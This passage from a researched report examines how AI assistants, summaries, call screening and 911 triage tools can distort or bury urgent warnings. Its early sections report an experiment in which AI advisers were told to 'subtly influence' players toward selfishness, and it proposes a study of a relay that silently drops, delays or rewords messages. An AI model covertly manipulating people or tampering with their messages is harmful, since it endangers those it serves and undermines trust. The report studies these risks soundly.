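| Nothing (control) | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, personalised | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

The personalised selfish assistant reduced contributions by about 14% and the number of prevented floods by about 46%. Threshold models predict such a steep drop when groups give only slightly more than they need. The control groups gave an average of 6.30 tokens per player and needed 6, so losing less than one token per player was enough to make the typical group fall short. Players who were told they would earn more by giving less ended up with the least money.

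The cooperative assistants' effect was clearest in the first round and then faded, while the selfish assistants' effect remained significant throughout. The set-up may explain part of this difference. The selfish assistants typically suggested giving two or three tokens less, while the cooperative ones suggested giving about one more. The control groups also prevented three floods in four, which left more room for harm than for improvement. Because the assistants advised players in every round, the results show that selfish advice kept working when repeated, but not that its effect would have lasted after the advice stopped.

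The players could not write to each other, so these assistants had no messages between them to hide, delay or change. Players saw only the group's total after each round. They knew that they were chatting with an AI, but not what its goal was. Its instructions were to "subtly influence" them and, in the selfish version, to play down the risk of disaster. The AI therefore acted more like a biased adviser than a biased message filter. The experiment is still evidence that an AI speaking to each member separately can push a group below its threshold, at least when the members cannot communicate with each other.

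### How many AI agents are in the group?

An AI system can also affect a group by joining it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 players described the same abstract shape, made of geometric tiles, over 40 rounds. In each round, players were paired at random and each wrote a sentence without seeing their partner's. The more similar the two sentences were, the more the pair earned. Some of the 24 players were language models, and the human players weren't told how many.

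An all-human group reached a similarity score of 0.695 by the end. The score was 8% higher when AI agents made up an eighth of the group, 23% lower when they made up a third, and 14.5% lower when they made up half. At three-quarters, the score was 0.725, but people were adopting the agents' way of describing the shape. The group with few agents talked about a sitting rabbit, while the one with many listed triangles and squares. People also agreed less with their group's final description when there were more agents.

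This is weak evidence for a general rule about how many agents a group can tolerate. The whole study had only 127 people, and the numbers in each condition match a single group of 24 for each share of agents. One group that happened to get stuck could produce the dip in the middle. When Chen and colleagues kept the share of agents at a third but used a smaller model, the score rose from 0.534 to 0.725. The choice of model may matter as much as the number of agents, or scores may vary a lot from group to group. The task, describing a shape for small payments, also has little in common with an emergency beyond the need to settle on shared words.

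How the agents behave may matter more than how many there are. When Chen and colleagues told agents to stick to their own wording, the group's score fell by another 9.6%. In a 2017 experiment, Shirado and Christakis found that bots acting partly at random improved coordination in networks of people. The results might differ because randomness helps a group abandon an arrangement that isn't working, though the two experiments used different tasks and very different kinds of agent.

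Shirado and Christakis later gave bots influence over who dealt with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), they studied 1,024 people in 64 networks who played a game about contributing to a shared good. Bots that could see only their own part of the network intervened when people chose their partners. Cooperation rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end, and this strategy worked better than the other bot strategies they tried. These bots helped by changing the network's connections. A system that weakened useful ones without people noticing would have the same kind of influence, but the experiment doesn't show how much damage it could do.

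### One person in the middle

Around 1950, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied the extreme case, in which every message has to pass through one point. Alex Bavelas had developed ways to measure how central a position in a network is, and Harold Leavitt tested the effects of centrality for his doctorate. For *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949), he seated 100 undergraduates in groups of five around a partitioned table. Each student had a card showing five of six possible symbols, and only one symbol appeared on all five cards. To find it, the students passed notes through slots, which Leavitt could open or block to create different networks.

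In the "wheel", four students could write only to the fifth. In the "circle", each could write to the two people on either side. Leavitt also tested a chain and a Y shape. Five groups used each pattern, and every group solved 15 problems.

| | Wheel | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct solution, group average | 32 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Fewest notes for a correct solution, group average | 8 | 19.6 |
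| Errors over 15 problems, median group | 4 | 14 |
| Confidence in the answers at the end, out of 5 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Enjoyment of the job, out of 100 | 47 | 66 |

Five people need at least eight notes: four to bring the information together and four to send out the answer. A group with a competent person in the middle therefore needed less than half as many notes as the circle, and at its best it was faster. This is an argument for having a dispatcher, or an AI system that does the same job. But Leavitt was cautious about the times because they varied so much between groups and because writing and passing notes took up most of each trial.

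In one wheel group, some students realised that it was quicker to send the one symbol missing from their card than the five symbols on it. The student in the middle didn't catch on, apparently took the incoming symbols for answers, and passed them on to everyone else as answers. The confusion lasted for several problems, although nobody had tampered with anything. The other students could not check with each other because all their slots led to the student in the middle. By analogy, an AI summary that misread a street's shorthand could fail in much the same way.

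Information could reach people in the circle by more than one route, which might have helped them catch mistakes, but the evidence for this is poor. Leavitt writes that the circle corrected 61% of its errors, a larger share than any other pattern, yet the averages he gives imply about 78% for the wheel. The circle did seem more open to a good idea, though with five groups per pattern this is a hint at most. In both circle groups where somebody thought of sending only the missing symbol, all five members took it up. That happened in just one of the four wheel groups where the idea appeared, and in at least one wheel group somebody ordered the student who suggested it to stop.

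### The missing experiment

None of these experiments used an AI that secretly interfered with people's messages to each other. A search of papers posted since June 2024 found no experiment in which an AI secretly dropped, delayed or reworded messages between people under time pressure, though one may exist outside those papers.

The closest studies added hidden AI participants to group discussions but did not alter what the human members wrote. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people discussed a task for ten minutes in three-member text chats without knowing that one or two of their teammates might be AI. The AI teammates had names such as Kevin or Stuart, as the people did, and were either supportive or contrarian. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised trials, mostly with groups of five, in which a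 bot raised arguments that nobody had considered. In some groups it appeared simply as "Alex".

A suitable experiment could combine Shirado's informant with Møller's threshold. Ten strangers would have three minutes to decide whether to pay to raise an embankment, and could communicate only by typed messages. One of them would see a river gauge. A flood would come in half of the sessions, and everyone would then lose their money unless at least six had paid. Every message would go through a relay, which would behave in one of six ways.

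| Condition | What the relay does | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Delivers everything at once | Baseline |
| Silent loss | Drops 20% of messages at random and marks them as delivered | Effect of losses that nobody sees |
| Announced loss | Drops the same share, but tells the sender each time | Whether it matters that the loss is silent |
| Targeted loss | Drops the same share, starting with the informant's warnings | Effect of choosing which messages to drop |
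| Delay | Holds 20% of messages for 30 seconds | Whether late messages do as much harm as lost ones |
| Rewording | Uses a language model to keep the topic and remove the instruction | Effect of a fluent but useless summary |

Comparing silent with announced message loss would test quiet degradation most directly. If groups coped well with announced losses but badly with silent ones, the harm would come largely from people not noticing the loss. If they did equally badly with both, silence would add little to the problem. Another version could filter out unfounded reassurance instead of random messages, to test whether a good filter saves people in a flood without causing needless mass evacuation when there is none.

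Each player should also have a second channel that bypasses the relay but costs 10 cents per message. A player's first paid message would show when they began to suspect the relay, without anyone asking them during the game. The faithful condition would show how often people suspect a fault that isn't there. Telling players about the tampering in advance would spoil the test, so they would have to consent in general terms and get a full explanation afterwards.

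The experiment would be large but feasible. Suppose groups with a faithful relay prevent 75% of floods, as Møller's control groups did, and the aim is to detect a fall to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 58 flood sessions per condition. Adding as many dry sessions brings the total to 1,160 people per condition. The first three conditions would need 3,480 people, fewer than the 4,348 who took part in all of Shirado and colleagues' experiments, and all six would need 6,960.

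The players would still be strangers at separate screens, with a few dollars at stake. In a real town, residents could knock on each other's doors, and some would notice that a message didn't sound like the neighbour who had supposedly written it.

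## What do assistants on phones and in inboxes do to urgent messages?

In January 2026, Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced two features for Gmail, which then had 3 billion users. Both resemble the flood town's mail assistant. One puts an AI summary at the top of an email thread with dozens of replies. The other, AI Inbox, is a separate view that picks out tasks and important messages.

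Google has also made Gmail's AI summaries free for personal accounts, starting with English speakers in the United States. eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Gmail 'AI Summaries' to 1B+ Users Worldwide* reported a later worldwide release in eight languages. eWeek based its estimate that about 1.5 billion people could get the summaries on Gmail's size and those languages, so it does not show how many people read them. In November, Google (2026) extended the feature to more users of Workspace, its email and office software for organisations. It is on by default there (Alamo, 2026, *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays*). According to *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* (Sood, 2026), it reaches only adults who have Gmail's "smart features" switched on.

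The full messages stay below the summary, so a mistake in the summary mainly harms people who read nothing else. The feature is meant for long threads, so a new warning in a single email would probably not get a summary, but a warning sent as a late reply in a long thread about something else would.

Google's AI Inbox has more influence over what people notice. It identifies a user's "VIPs" from whom they email often, who is in their contacts, and what relationships it can infer from their mail. Few people's VIPs would include a county flood officer. But Google's examples of what should appear at the top include a bill due tomorrow, so an email that says "leave before dark" might rank highly because it has a deadline.

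That email would first have to get past an older filter. Android Authority (2026) found that AI Inbox highlights only mail in Gmail's Primary tab, so it misses anything Gmail has already sorted into other tabs, such as Promotions. If the older filter left 95% of warnings in Primary and AI Inbox highlighted 90% of those, only about 86% of all warnings would be highlighted, a smaller share than either filter lets through on its own.

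For now, AI Inbox reaches far fewer people than the summaries do. Google first released it to its highest-paying American subscribers, then extended it to two cheaper plans, according to Android Authority. In October it reached Workspace users, but only English speakers in the United States, according to *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (Mehta, 2026).

Microsoft's Copilot can mark Outlook emails as high or low priority, and Slack and Microsoft Teams can summarise workplace conversations. WhatsApp introduced summaries of unread messages in June 2025, at first in English in the United States. Users have to request them.

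| Feature | What it does | On by default? | Who can use it | Where the original is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail thread summaries | Condense a long thread | Yes | Personal and work accounts, in at least eight languages | Below the summary |
| Gmail AI Inbox | Picks out important mail | Separate view | Some paying subscribers and Workspace users in the US | In the ordinary inbox, one tap away |
| Outlook priority labels | Mark mail as high or low priority | No | Organisations that pay for Copilot | In the inbox |
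| WhatsApp summaries | Condense unread messages | No | US English speakers at launch | In the chat |
| iPhone notification summaries | Replace several previews with one line | Depends on the app and the user's choices | Newer iPhones | One tap away |
| iPhone call screening | Asks unknown callers why they are calling | No | iPhones with iOS 26 or later | No original, but sometimes a transcript |
| Pixel automatic call screening | Does the same and hangs up on suspected spam | No | Pixel phones in the US | No original, but a transcript |

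Someone who reads a bad summary can still open the message, but if a call ends before the phone rings, they have at most a few words of text to read.

### An evacuation call from an unknown number

Many American counties use automated calls to tell people to evacuate. Washoe County, Nevada, signed residents up for emergency alerts using contact details from their sewer accounts, according to the county's *Most county, city residents automatically enrolled in new emergency alert software*. People who never signed up themselves are unlikely to have saved the number that will call them.

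On an iPhone, one setting determines what happens to calls from numbers the user hasn't saved. Apple's *Manage unknown callers on iPhone* lists three options. "Never" lets the phone ring as usual, and "Silence" sends the call to voicemail. With "Ask Reason for Calling", the phone answers without ringing, asks the caller for a name and a reason, and rings after the caller replies (Apple, 2025). According to MacRumors' *iOS 26*, the caller then waits on hold while the user reads the reply as text and decides whether to pick up.

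Unlike a neighbour, a recorded evacuation order cannot answer the iPhone's call-screening prompt. The outcome depends on the software that dials the numbers. NICE's *Apple's iOS 26 call screening update and SmartReach (formerly LiveVox)* (2025) describes how one such system for businesses treats the prompt as an answering machine. Most of NICE's clients have set the system to hang up on answering machines, so it can end the call before the phone rings. If the system leaves a message instead, the words appear on the user's screen almost at once.

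A third possibility is that the recording starts to play while the phone is still silent. In a test version of iOS 26, the silence lasted 30 seconds if the caller gave no information, according to Twilio's *What Businesses Need to Know About iOS 26* (2025). CSG, which sells customer-communication software, advises businesses to plan for people who join a recording partway through. If an evacuation order gave the street names only once, in its first ten seconds, anyone who picked up after the silence would miss them. Repeating the names would solve most of this problem.

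Verifying a caller's identity doesn't prevent screening. NICE and Twilio both report that the iPhone screens officially registered business numbers like any others, though NICE found that some calls from local numbers weren't fully screened. Both companies tested commercial calls, so we can only infer that evacuation calls would be treated the same way.

An iPhone user may not find out about a call if the caller hangs up without answering the prompt. In a post called *PSA*, a contributor to Apple's developer forum described testing this on a trial version of iOS 26.1, and wrote that the same problems had occurred on 26.0. The phone's screen stayed dark and showed no missed-call notice, and the call appeared only in the list of recent calls. When the caller did answer the prompt, the phone rang and then left a notice with a transcript. These are one person's tests of early software, and Apple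 has since released iOS 27. If the fault affected an evacuation call, it could go unnoticed, because the county's records might show that a machine had answered and the resident would have no reason to check the list.

After someone calls the emergency services, Apple turns off call screening on their phone for 24 hours. This should help a dispatcher ring back, but it doesn't help people who don't yet know there is an emergency. The phone of the woman who dialled the emergency number about the old man at number 14 would stop screening calls, but his would still screen the neighbour because he hasn't called anyone.

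### What alert providers tell residents to do

Local governments and their suppliers knew about missed alert calls before iOS 26. Everbridge, whose software many governments use to send alerts, warned that its calls went straight to voicemail on iPhones with an older setting for silencing unknown callers. It recommends that people save the number and that organisations leave a voicemail and also send alerts in other ways. Everbridge's *Mobile* (2025) explains that Apple's Focus mode, which limits interruptions, can also hide notifications from Everbridge's own app.

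Saving a warning system's number works only while the number stays the same. Contra Costa County, California, replaced its caller ID of ten zeros with an ordinary phone number and asked residents to save the new number and allow it to ring when the phone was on Do Not Disturb (Contra Costa County Community Warning System, *Important Announcement from the Community Warning System*, 2020). Kensington Fire Protection District's *Enabling Mobile Phone Emergency Bypass Feature* gives its residents the same advice. The Markup (2024) also recommends checking old registrations, because a government that changes supplier might not transfer everyone's details.

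Some of these failures happen without AI. The Southern Marin Fire District warns residents of Marin County, California, that they won't hear an alert call at night if Do Not Disturb is on, though landlines will ring. In Queensland, some people blocked a number the state had used during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lockyer Valley Regional Council's *How to Unblock the Emergency Alert Number on an iPhone* told them that they would miss warnings about future threats to life.

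Users' reports are harder to interpret. Cooltt (2025), in *Phone won't ring for contacts not in contacts list*, wrote that calls from a cardiac team had stopped ringing on his wife's iPhone after the update to iOS 26. ACuculich (2025), in *ios 26 not turning call filtering off*, complained that the update had switched the filters on automatically. That conflicts with Twilio's account and with guidance from Spruce Health, which tells medical practices that spam silencing is on by default but call screening is off. People can easily confuse these settings, and someone expecting a call from a hospital might not know which one to change.

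Google's call screening could also mistake an urgent call for spam. *Screen your calls before you answer them* explains that a Pixel phone with automatic screening shows a silent notice while an assistant questions the caller. If the assistant classifies the call as spam, the phone hangs up. Google warns that the assistant won't always understand what callers say, which is a concern when a frightened person is shouting over wind. In the countries where Google lists only manual screening, including Britain, Australia and Japan, users choose to screen each call when it comes in, so they at least know that someone is calling.

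### Texts, and alerts that avoid the filters

If a county texts residents instead, its messages may also be filtered. Twilio describes an iPhone option that moves texts from unknown senders into a separate folder, with a small count of unread messages but no sound or vibration. In the test version, the option was off by default except in Brazil, China and India. Texts that the phone classifies as spam arrive with no sound, vibration or count.

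The phone also looks for time-sensitive texts from unknown numbers and shows them in the main list for one hour. Apple had verification codes and order confirmations in mind. If the phone recognised the flood officer's ten-past-four warning as urgent, the text would leave the main list at ten past five, almost three hours before the water was due.

Cell broadcast avoids all of this because it is neither a call nor a text from a phone number. Apple's *Government, Emergency and Enhanced Safety Alerts on iPhone* says that government alerts are on by default and play an alarm-like sound. Users can turn some of them off, depending on the country. American authorities scheduled a national test for 17 November 2026, and AppleInsider's *Your iPhone will sound the Emergency Alert System alarm on Tuesday afternoon* (2026) told readers to expect the alarm.

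Apple has also added Enhanced Safety Alerts, which it delivers itself over Wi-Fi and mobile data in the United States and Taiwan. The alerts use information from official sources, and Apple says they may arrive before the government's own alert. They give residents another chance to hear about a flood and give Apple a more direct role in warning people.

### How often are AI summaries wrong?

In December 2024 the BBC complained to Apple about a notification that carried the BBC's name. Apple's software had condensed several BBC headlines into one line, which first falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The rest of the line correctly summarised two other stories, which may have made the false one easier to believe.

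Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025 and italicised other apps' summaries so that users could recognise them. With iOS 26 it brought news summaries back as an option, with a warning that they may change a headline's meaning. Readers could always see the original headlines with one tap, but they had little reason to check because the false summary was fluent and seemed to come from the BBC.

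The Apple case gives no error rate, because nobody outside the company could count the correct summaries. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters), measured errors in a related task. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45%, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. The accuracy figure matters most for emergencies, because a missing citation would not stop anyone from evacuating. But these assistants had to find the news themselves, which is harder than condensing a message they already have.

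In the 2025 paper *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts. The models often turned a finding about the patients in one study into a claim about patients in general. AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such overgeneralisations, and asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse. By analogy, a summary of a flood warning might change "people on Mill Lane should leave" to "residents should leave", which would send too many people onto the roads but would probably not cause any drownings.

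Omissions are more dangerous in a flood. Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians check AI-written notes of medical consultations, reported an omission rate of 3.45%, more than twice the rate of invented content. The clinicians judged about one in six omissions to be major. Medical notes are meant to be complete, but a phone summarising eighty chat messages in one line must leave out nearly everything, so it needs to keep the one message about the river.

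All three studies tested models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may well do better. The studies show what kinds of mistakes to look for, but their percentages are not a reliable estimate of how often an assistant on a phone bought this year would mishandle a flood warning.

### Chatbots in live disasters

People who receive a warning often look for confirmation before they act, a behaviour disaster researchers call milling. They may ring a relative, look out of the window or, increasingly, ask a chatbot. A chatbot that answers questions about an official warning is an intermediary between the agency and the public, even though the agency never chose to use it.

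In July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula led to tsunami warnings around the Pacific. SFGATE reported that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that Hawaii's warning had been cancelled while it was still in force. The waves did little damage there, so the mistake did no visible harm, but in a more destructive tsunami it could have led people to return to the beach while it was still dangerous.

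Grok made different mistakes after gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025. Gizmodo reported that Grok misidentified the bystander who had disarmed one of the attackers, and described a video of him as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. These errors were less likely than the false cancellation to put someone in immediate danger.

Both cases involve Grok, but Grok answers in public, where journalists can see it, while most people consult ChatGPT or Gemini in private, so the cases don't establish that Grok is worse than other chatbots. We also can't tell from them how many people relied on the answers. In a YouGov poll included in *A system under strain* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, only 20% of British adults trusted AI tools to provide accurate information, so many of them might check elsewhere. Full Fact wants the law to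 require major AI systems to have crisis communication plans. It would be useful for such a plan to include showing the current official warning, with the time of its last update, above anything the chatbot writes.

### When everyone's assistant makes the same mistake

Suppose ten households on a street each have an assistant with a 20% chance of burying a flood warning. The street is safe if one household sees the warning and knocks on the other doors. If the assistants make mistakes independently, the chance that all ten bury it is about one in ten million. If all ten run the same model and it treats the warning the same way in every household, the chance is 20%.

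Real assistants would probably be somewhere in between. Say there is a 10% chance that something in the wording misleads all of them, and that separate mistakes bring each household's total risk of missing the warning to 20%. The chance that the whole street misses it is then still about 10%. Adding more households barely changes that, because almost all of it comes from the shared mistake.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms hiring from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can use either a common algorithm or its own less accurate evaluator. Each may do better with the algorithm, whatever the others do, but the firms can make worse hires overall than if they had all used their own evaluators, because a second firm using the same ranking adds no second opinion. People choosing a mail assistant could face a similar problem. The most accurate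 one is a sensible choice for each household, but if everyone on a street uses it, no neighbour has a different assistant that might catch its mistakes.

Choosing models from different companies may do less to prevent shared mistakes than people expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar mistakes, but so did the larger and more accurate models from different developers.

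Answering multiple-choice questions is quite different from sorting mail. Assistants also use each person's contacts and reading habits, so the same model could treat one warning differently in two inboxes, which would make mistakes coincide less often. But if a county sends everyone the same email and it looks like a newsletter, every assistant could misfile it for the same reason. Shared models would make such a problem easier to fix, because the county could test its warning templates on the few most common assistants and correct the problem for most of the town at once.

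### What people miss without an assistant

Automated calls from unknown numbers were already a poor way to reach people before phones screened them. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, only 19% of Americans said they generally answered their mobile phone when they didn't recognise the number. Another 67% wouldn't answer but would check a voicemail, and 14% would ignore both. Call screening could therefore help a neighbour or county employee get through, since "your street is flooding" on the screen is more persuasive than an unfamiliar number. Screening is most likely to do harm when a recorded call ends without leaving a message, because the phone may not ring even for people who would have answered.

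Inboxes have a similar problem. Microsoft reported in 2025 that the average user of its office software received 117 emails and 153 Teams messages each workday. A flood warning among them is easy to miss, and an assistant that spotted the warning would be valuable.

Suppose 70% of a town's residents would notice an urgent email without an assistant. With one, 90% would notice it if the assistant ranks it correctly, and 10% if the assistant misranks it. On average, more residents would notice the email with the assistant as long as it misranks such emails less than a quarter of the time. If it misranks them 10% of the time, an average of 82% of residents would notice.

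The average can be misleading if the whole town uses the same assistant and it gets a given warning right or wrong for everyone. The same error rate can then help or harm the town, depending on how many residents need to notice the warning. If the town needs 60%, it would almost always have managed without the assistant, but with it fails in one flood out of ten. If it needs 75%, it would almost always have failed without the assistant, but with it succeeds nine times out of ten.

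## How is AI used on emergency calls, and what does it miss?

At ten past four, a resident of the flood town could still have opened the original email or asked a neighbour. By half past seven, people are calling the emergency number. The call centre has chosen the software, and callers have no other number to try. AI can be used at several points between the first ring and the dispatch of a crew.

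| Stage of the call | What the AI does | How it could lose the message |
|---|---|---|
| Someone rings the non-emergency line | Answers, gives information or takes a report | It takes an emergency for a routine enquiry |
| Every call-taker is busy | Checks whether the call repeats a known incident | It takes a second emergency for the first |
| The caller speaks | Transcribes or translates | A wrong or missing word changes the meaning |
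| The call-taker asks questions | Suggests a diagnosis or a transfer | A wrong suggestion persuades the call-taker |
| The centre sets priorities | Sorts calls by urgency | A serious call waits behind lesser ones |

An overview by CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, describes several uses of AI on emergency calls, including voice assistants that help prioritise calls and tools that translate speech and texts as they come in.

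*Survey* (Carey, 2026), a report on answers from 740 emergency communications professionals, found that 42% of emergency (911) call centres in the United States are using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure includes centres that are still comparing products, so the share in live use is presumably lower. The respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

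The year before, the professional association NENA ran a survey with Carbyne, a company that sells emergency-call software (*Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available*, 2025). According to the trade site EMS1, the survey received 1,379 responses, and one of the report's predictions was that automated triage would move quickly from testing to routine use. Carbyne has a commercial interest in that prediction.

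Staff shortages explain much of the demand for AI on emergency calls. One in four jobs at 911 centres was vacant between 2019 and 2022, according to two dispatch organisations cited by the National Criminal Justice Association (NCJA). Some callers may wait a long time or get no answer.

### Calls that end without a person

In Monterey County, California, an AI system answers non-emergency calls, such as complaints about noise or a badly parked car. In April 2024 it took 9,635 calls and resolved 2,920 of them, about 30%, without a call-taker, at a cost of $1,000 a month or less. The county's 911 director gave these figures in a publication by NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency. Elsewhere, NTIA credits AI with cutting non-emergency call volume by up to 40% at another centre, Jeffcom 911. A regional centre in Massachusetts is introducing AI for non-emergency calls in phases, with support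 for several languages, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

These systems free call-takers to deal with fires and heart attacks, but a count of resolved calls doesn't indicate whether the AI was right to end them. The 2,920 could include a call from someone whose chest pain the AI mistook for a question about clinic hours. If the AI made a mistake like this on one in a thousand of those calls, about three people that month would have gone without help, and the published figure would have been the same. Ringing back a sample of callers would show how often this happens.

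New Orleans goes further and uses AI on some 911 calls. When cars collide on a busy road, dozens of drivers may report it, and somebody with a different emergency can get stuck behind them. The city's emergency communications agency uses a Carbyne tool to screen out these repeat reports. According to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026), the tool can take a call only when every call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of an already reported crash. It then checks whether the caller means the same crash. If so, it can give information or updates; otherwise, it passes the call to a human dispatcher.

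A Louisiana newspaper ran a headline saying that AI would answer 911 calls "instead of a human". Karl Fasold, who runs the 911 agency, objected that it had already been using the tool for about two years, only for calls about crashes, and had not replaced anyone with it. The agency also says safeguards let callers reach a person.

A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.5 hectares, which is large enough to contain two separate crashes. Suppose a lorry hits a car at a junction, and ten minutes later a motorcyclist falls off 150 metres back while swerving to avoid the queue. A driver who rings about the motorcyclist would report a crash on the same road, from inside the same circle. If the tool asks whether she means the crash at the junction, she may say yes because she doesn't know there are two. She then hears that help is on its way, but it is going to the junction and not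 to the motorcyclist.

Even a correct match can lose information, since the sixth person to ring about the lorry may be the first to notice that the car is on fire. Both examples are hypothetical and based on the published description of the tool, not on actual events in New Orleans.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the risk that a tool will mistake a new emergency for a repeat report. If one in 50 calls from near a known crash were about a separate emergency, a tool that labelled every call a repeat would be right 98% of the time but miss all the separate emergencies. The agency would need to know what share of those emergencies reach a person.

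### What the software hears

New Orleans also uses AI to transcribe and translate the start of a call while the call-taker waits for an interpreter. Fasold told NTIA that the team valued these tools despite the difficulties of adopting them early, and that the centre had become better at meeting its targets for answering calls. A rough translation in those first seconds may be much better than none for a caller who speaks no English.

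However, speech recognition software is less accurate for some speakers than for others. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five companies' systems on interviews with Black and white Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are now old, and people in interviews are calmer than people reporting a fire, so neither percentage applies to a call centre today. The gap is still a good reason to measure errors separately for each accent and language callers use, on real calls with wind and shouting in the background.

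Transcription errors can also carry over into later steps. NTIA describes systems that turn speech into text and then pick out urgent keywords. If the transcript omits the word "breathing", the keyword search can't flag it, and a call-taker who relies on it may not realise that anything is missing.

### Copenhagen: better detection, similar results

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the person may die within minutes unless somebody starts chest compressions. A dispatcher can tell the caller how to do them, but must first recognise the arrest from what a frightened bystander says. Blomberg and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, ran AI on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from Copenhagen, 918 of which were about a cardiac arrest.

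| | AI | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cardiac arrests recognised (sensitivity) | 84.1% | 72.5% |
| Share of other calls correctly left alone (specificity) | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 20.9% | 33.0% |
| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |

The AI missed about 146 cardiac arrests, and the dispatchers missed about 252. But the AI also raised roughly 2,900 false alarms, compared with 1,300 for the dispatchers. Its specificity was only slightly lower, but nearly all emergency calls concern something other than cardiac arrest, so a small difference produces many more false alarms. That is about 15 extra false alarms for each extra arrest recognised, which many people would accept when a false alarm means a few more questions about breathing.

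Blomberg and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether dispatchers would do better with the AI's help, which the recordings couldn't show. It was published in 2021 as *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*. The AI analysed 169,049 live calls and identified 5,242 as suspected cardiac arrests. An alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen for a random half of those, while dispatchers handled the rest as usual, without an alert.

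Among the confirmed cardiac arrests that the AI suspected, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Dispatchers were already catching nine in ten of these arrests without the alert, so there was little room for improvement. About seven in eight alerts were false alarms, which may have taught dispatchers to discount them. The trial included only 654 confirmed arrests, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it shows that a centre can't infer how well its staff will perform with an AI system from how well the system performs on its own.

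### Seattle: a prompt to send callers elsewhere

Corti, the Danish company behind the Copenhagen software, started listening to Seattle's calls before the pandemic to test how well its software could detect cardiac arrest there. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the fire department signed a data-sharing agreement in 2019 and at first used Corti's AI only to check completed calls, since staff could review just a small share of them. In December 2023 the department switched on live prompts to divert less serious calls. The AI now monitors every 911 medical call, and when it flags that a caller may have a low-level problem, it shows the dispatcher a message suggesting a transfer to a nurse line in Texas.

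American Medical Response, the city's ambulance contractor, runs the nurse line. Its nurses can give advice, arrange virtual care, send a patient to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* explains that in 2022 the department exempted nurse-ordered ambulances from the city's time standards and from tracking. That year a 71-year-old woman, Pamela Hogan, waited more than ten hours for one of these ambulances, despite calling 911 again several times. She died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit by her estate, which the contractor settled in 2026. The live AI prompts did not yet exist, so they played no part in her death, but her case shows how much can depend on the kind of transfer that the AI now suggests.

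In a 2024 Corti press release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50% rise in transfers, which the department later corrected to 32%. The rise is good if the extra callers had minor problems, but not if some of them needed an ambulance quickly. In May 2026 the department had no figures to share on whether callers were better or worse off. Sayre had also hoped the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at more similar rates, but said this had not happened. He still considered the system proven and wanted to extend it to more serious calls.

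The department argues that demand is rising quickly and its crews are limited. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told the city council in September 2026 that the choice "still rests with the dispatcher". The department describes its approach as conservative and doesn't penalise dispatchers who ignore a prompt. Corti says its contract bars it from using Seattle's data to train models for other customers. The University of Washington is now evaluating the programme.

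Leaving the decision to a dispatcher is a safeguard, but the AI's mistakes can still do harm. If the prompts caused even part of the 32% rise, they changed what happened to many callers. The prompts that Beekman describes also push only towards a transfer. If the AI overlooks a minor problem, the dispatcher decides as before, and an ambulance may make an unnecessary trip. But a seriously ill person may wait for hours if the AI wrongly suggests a transfer and the dispatcher agrees.

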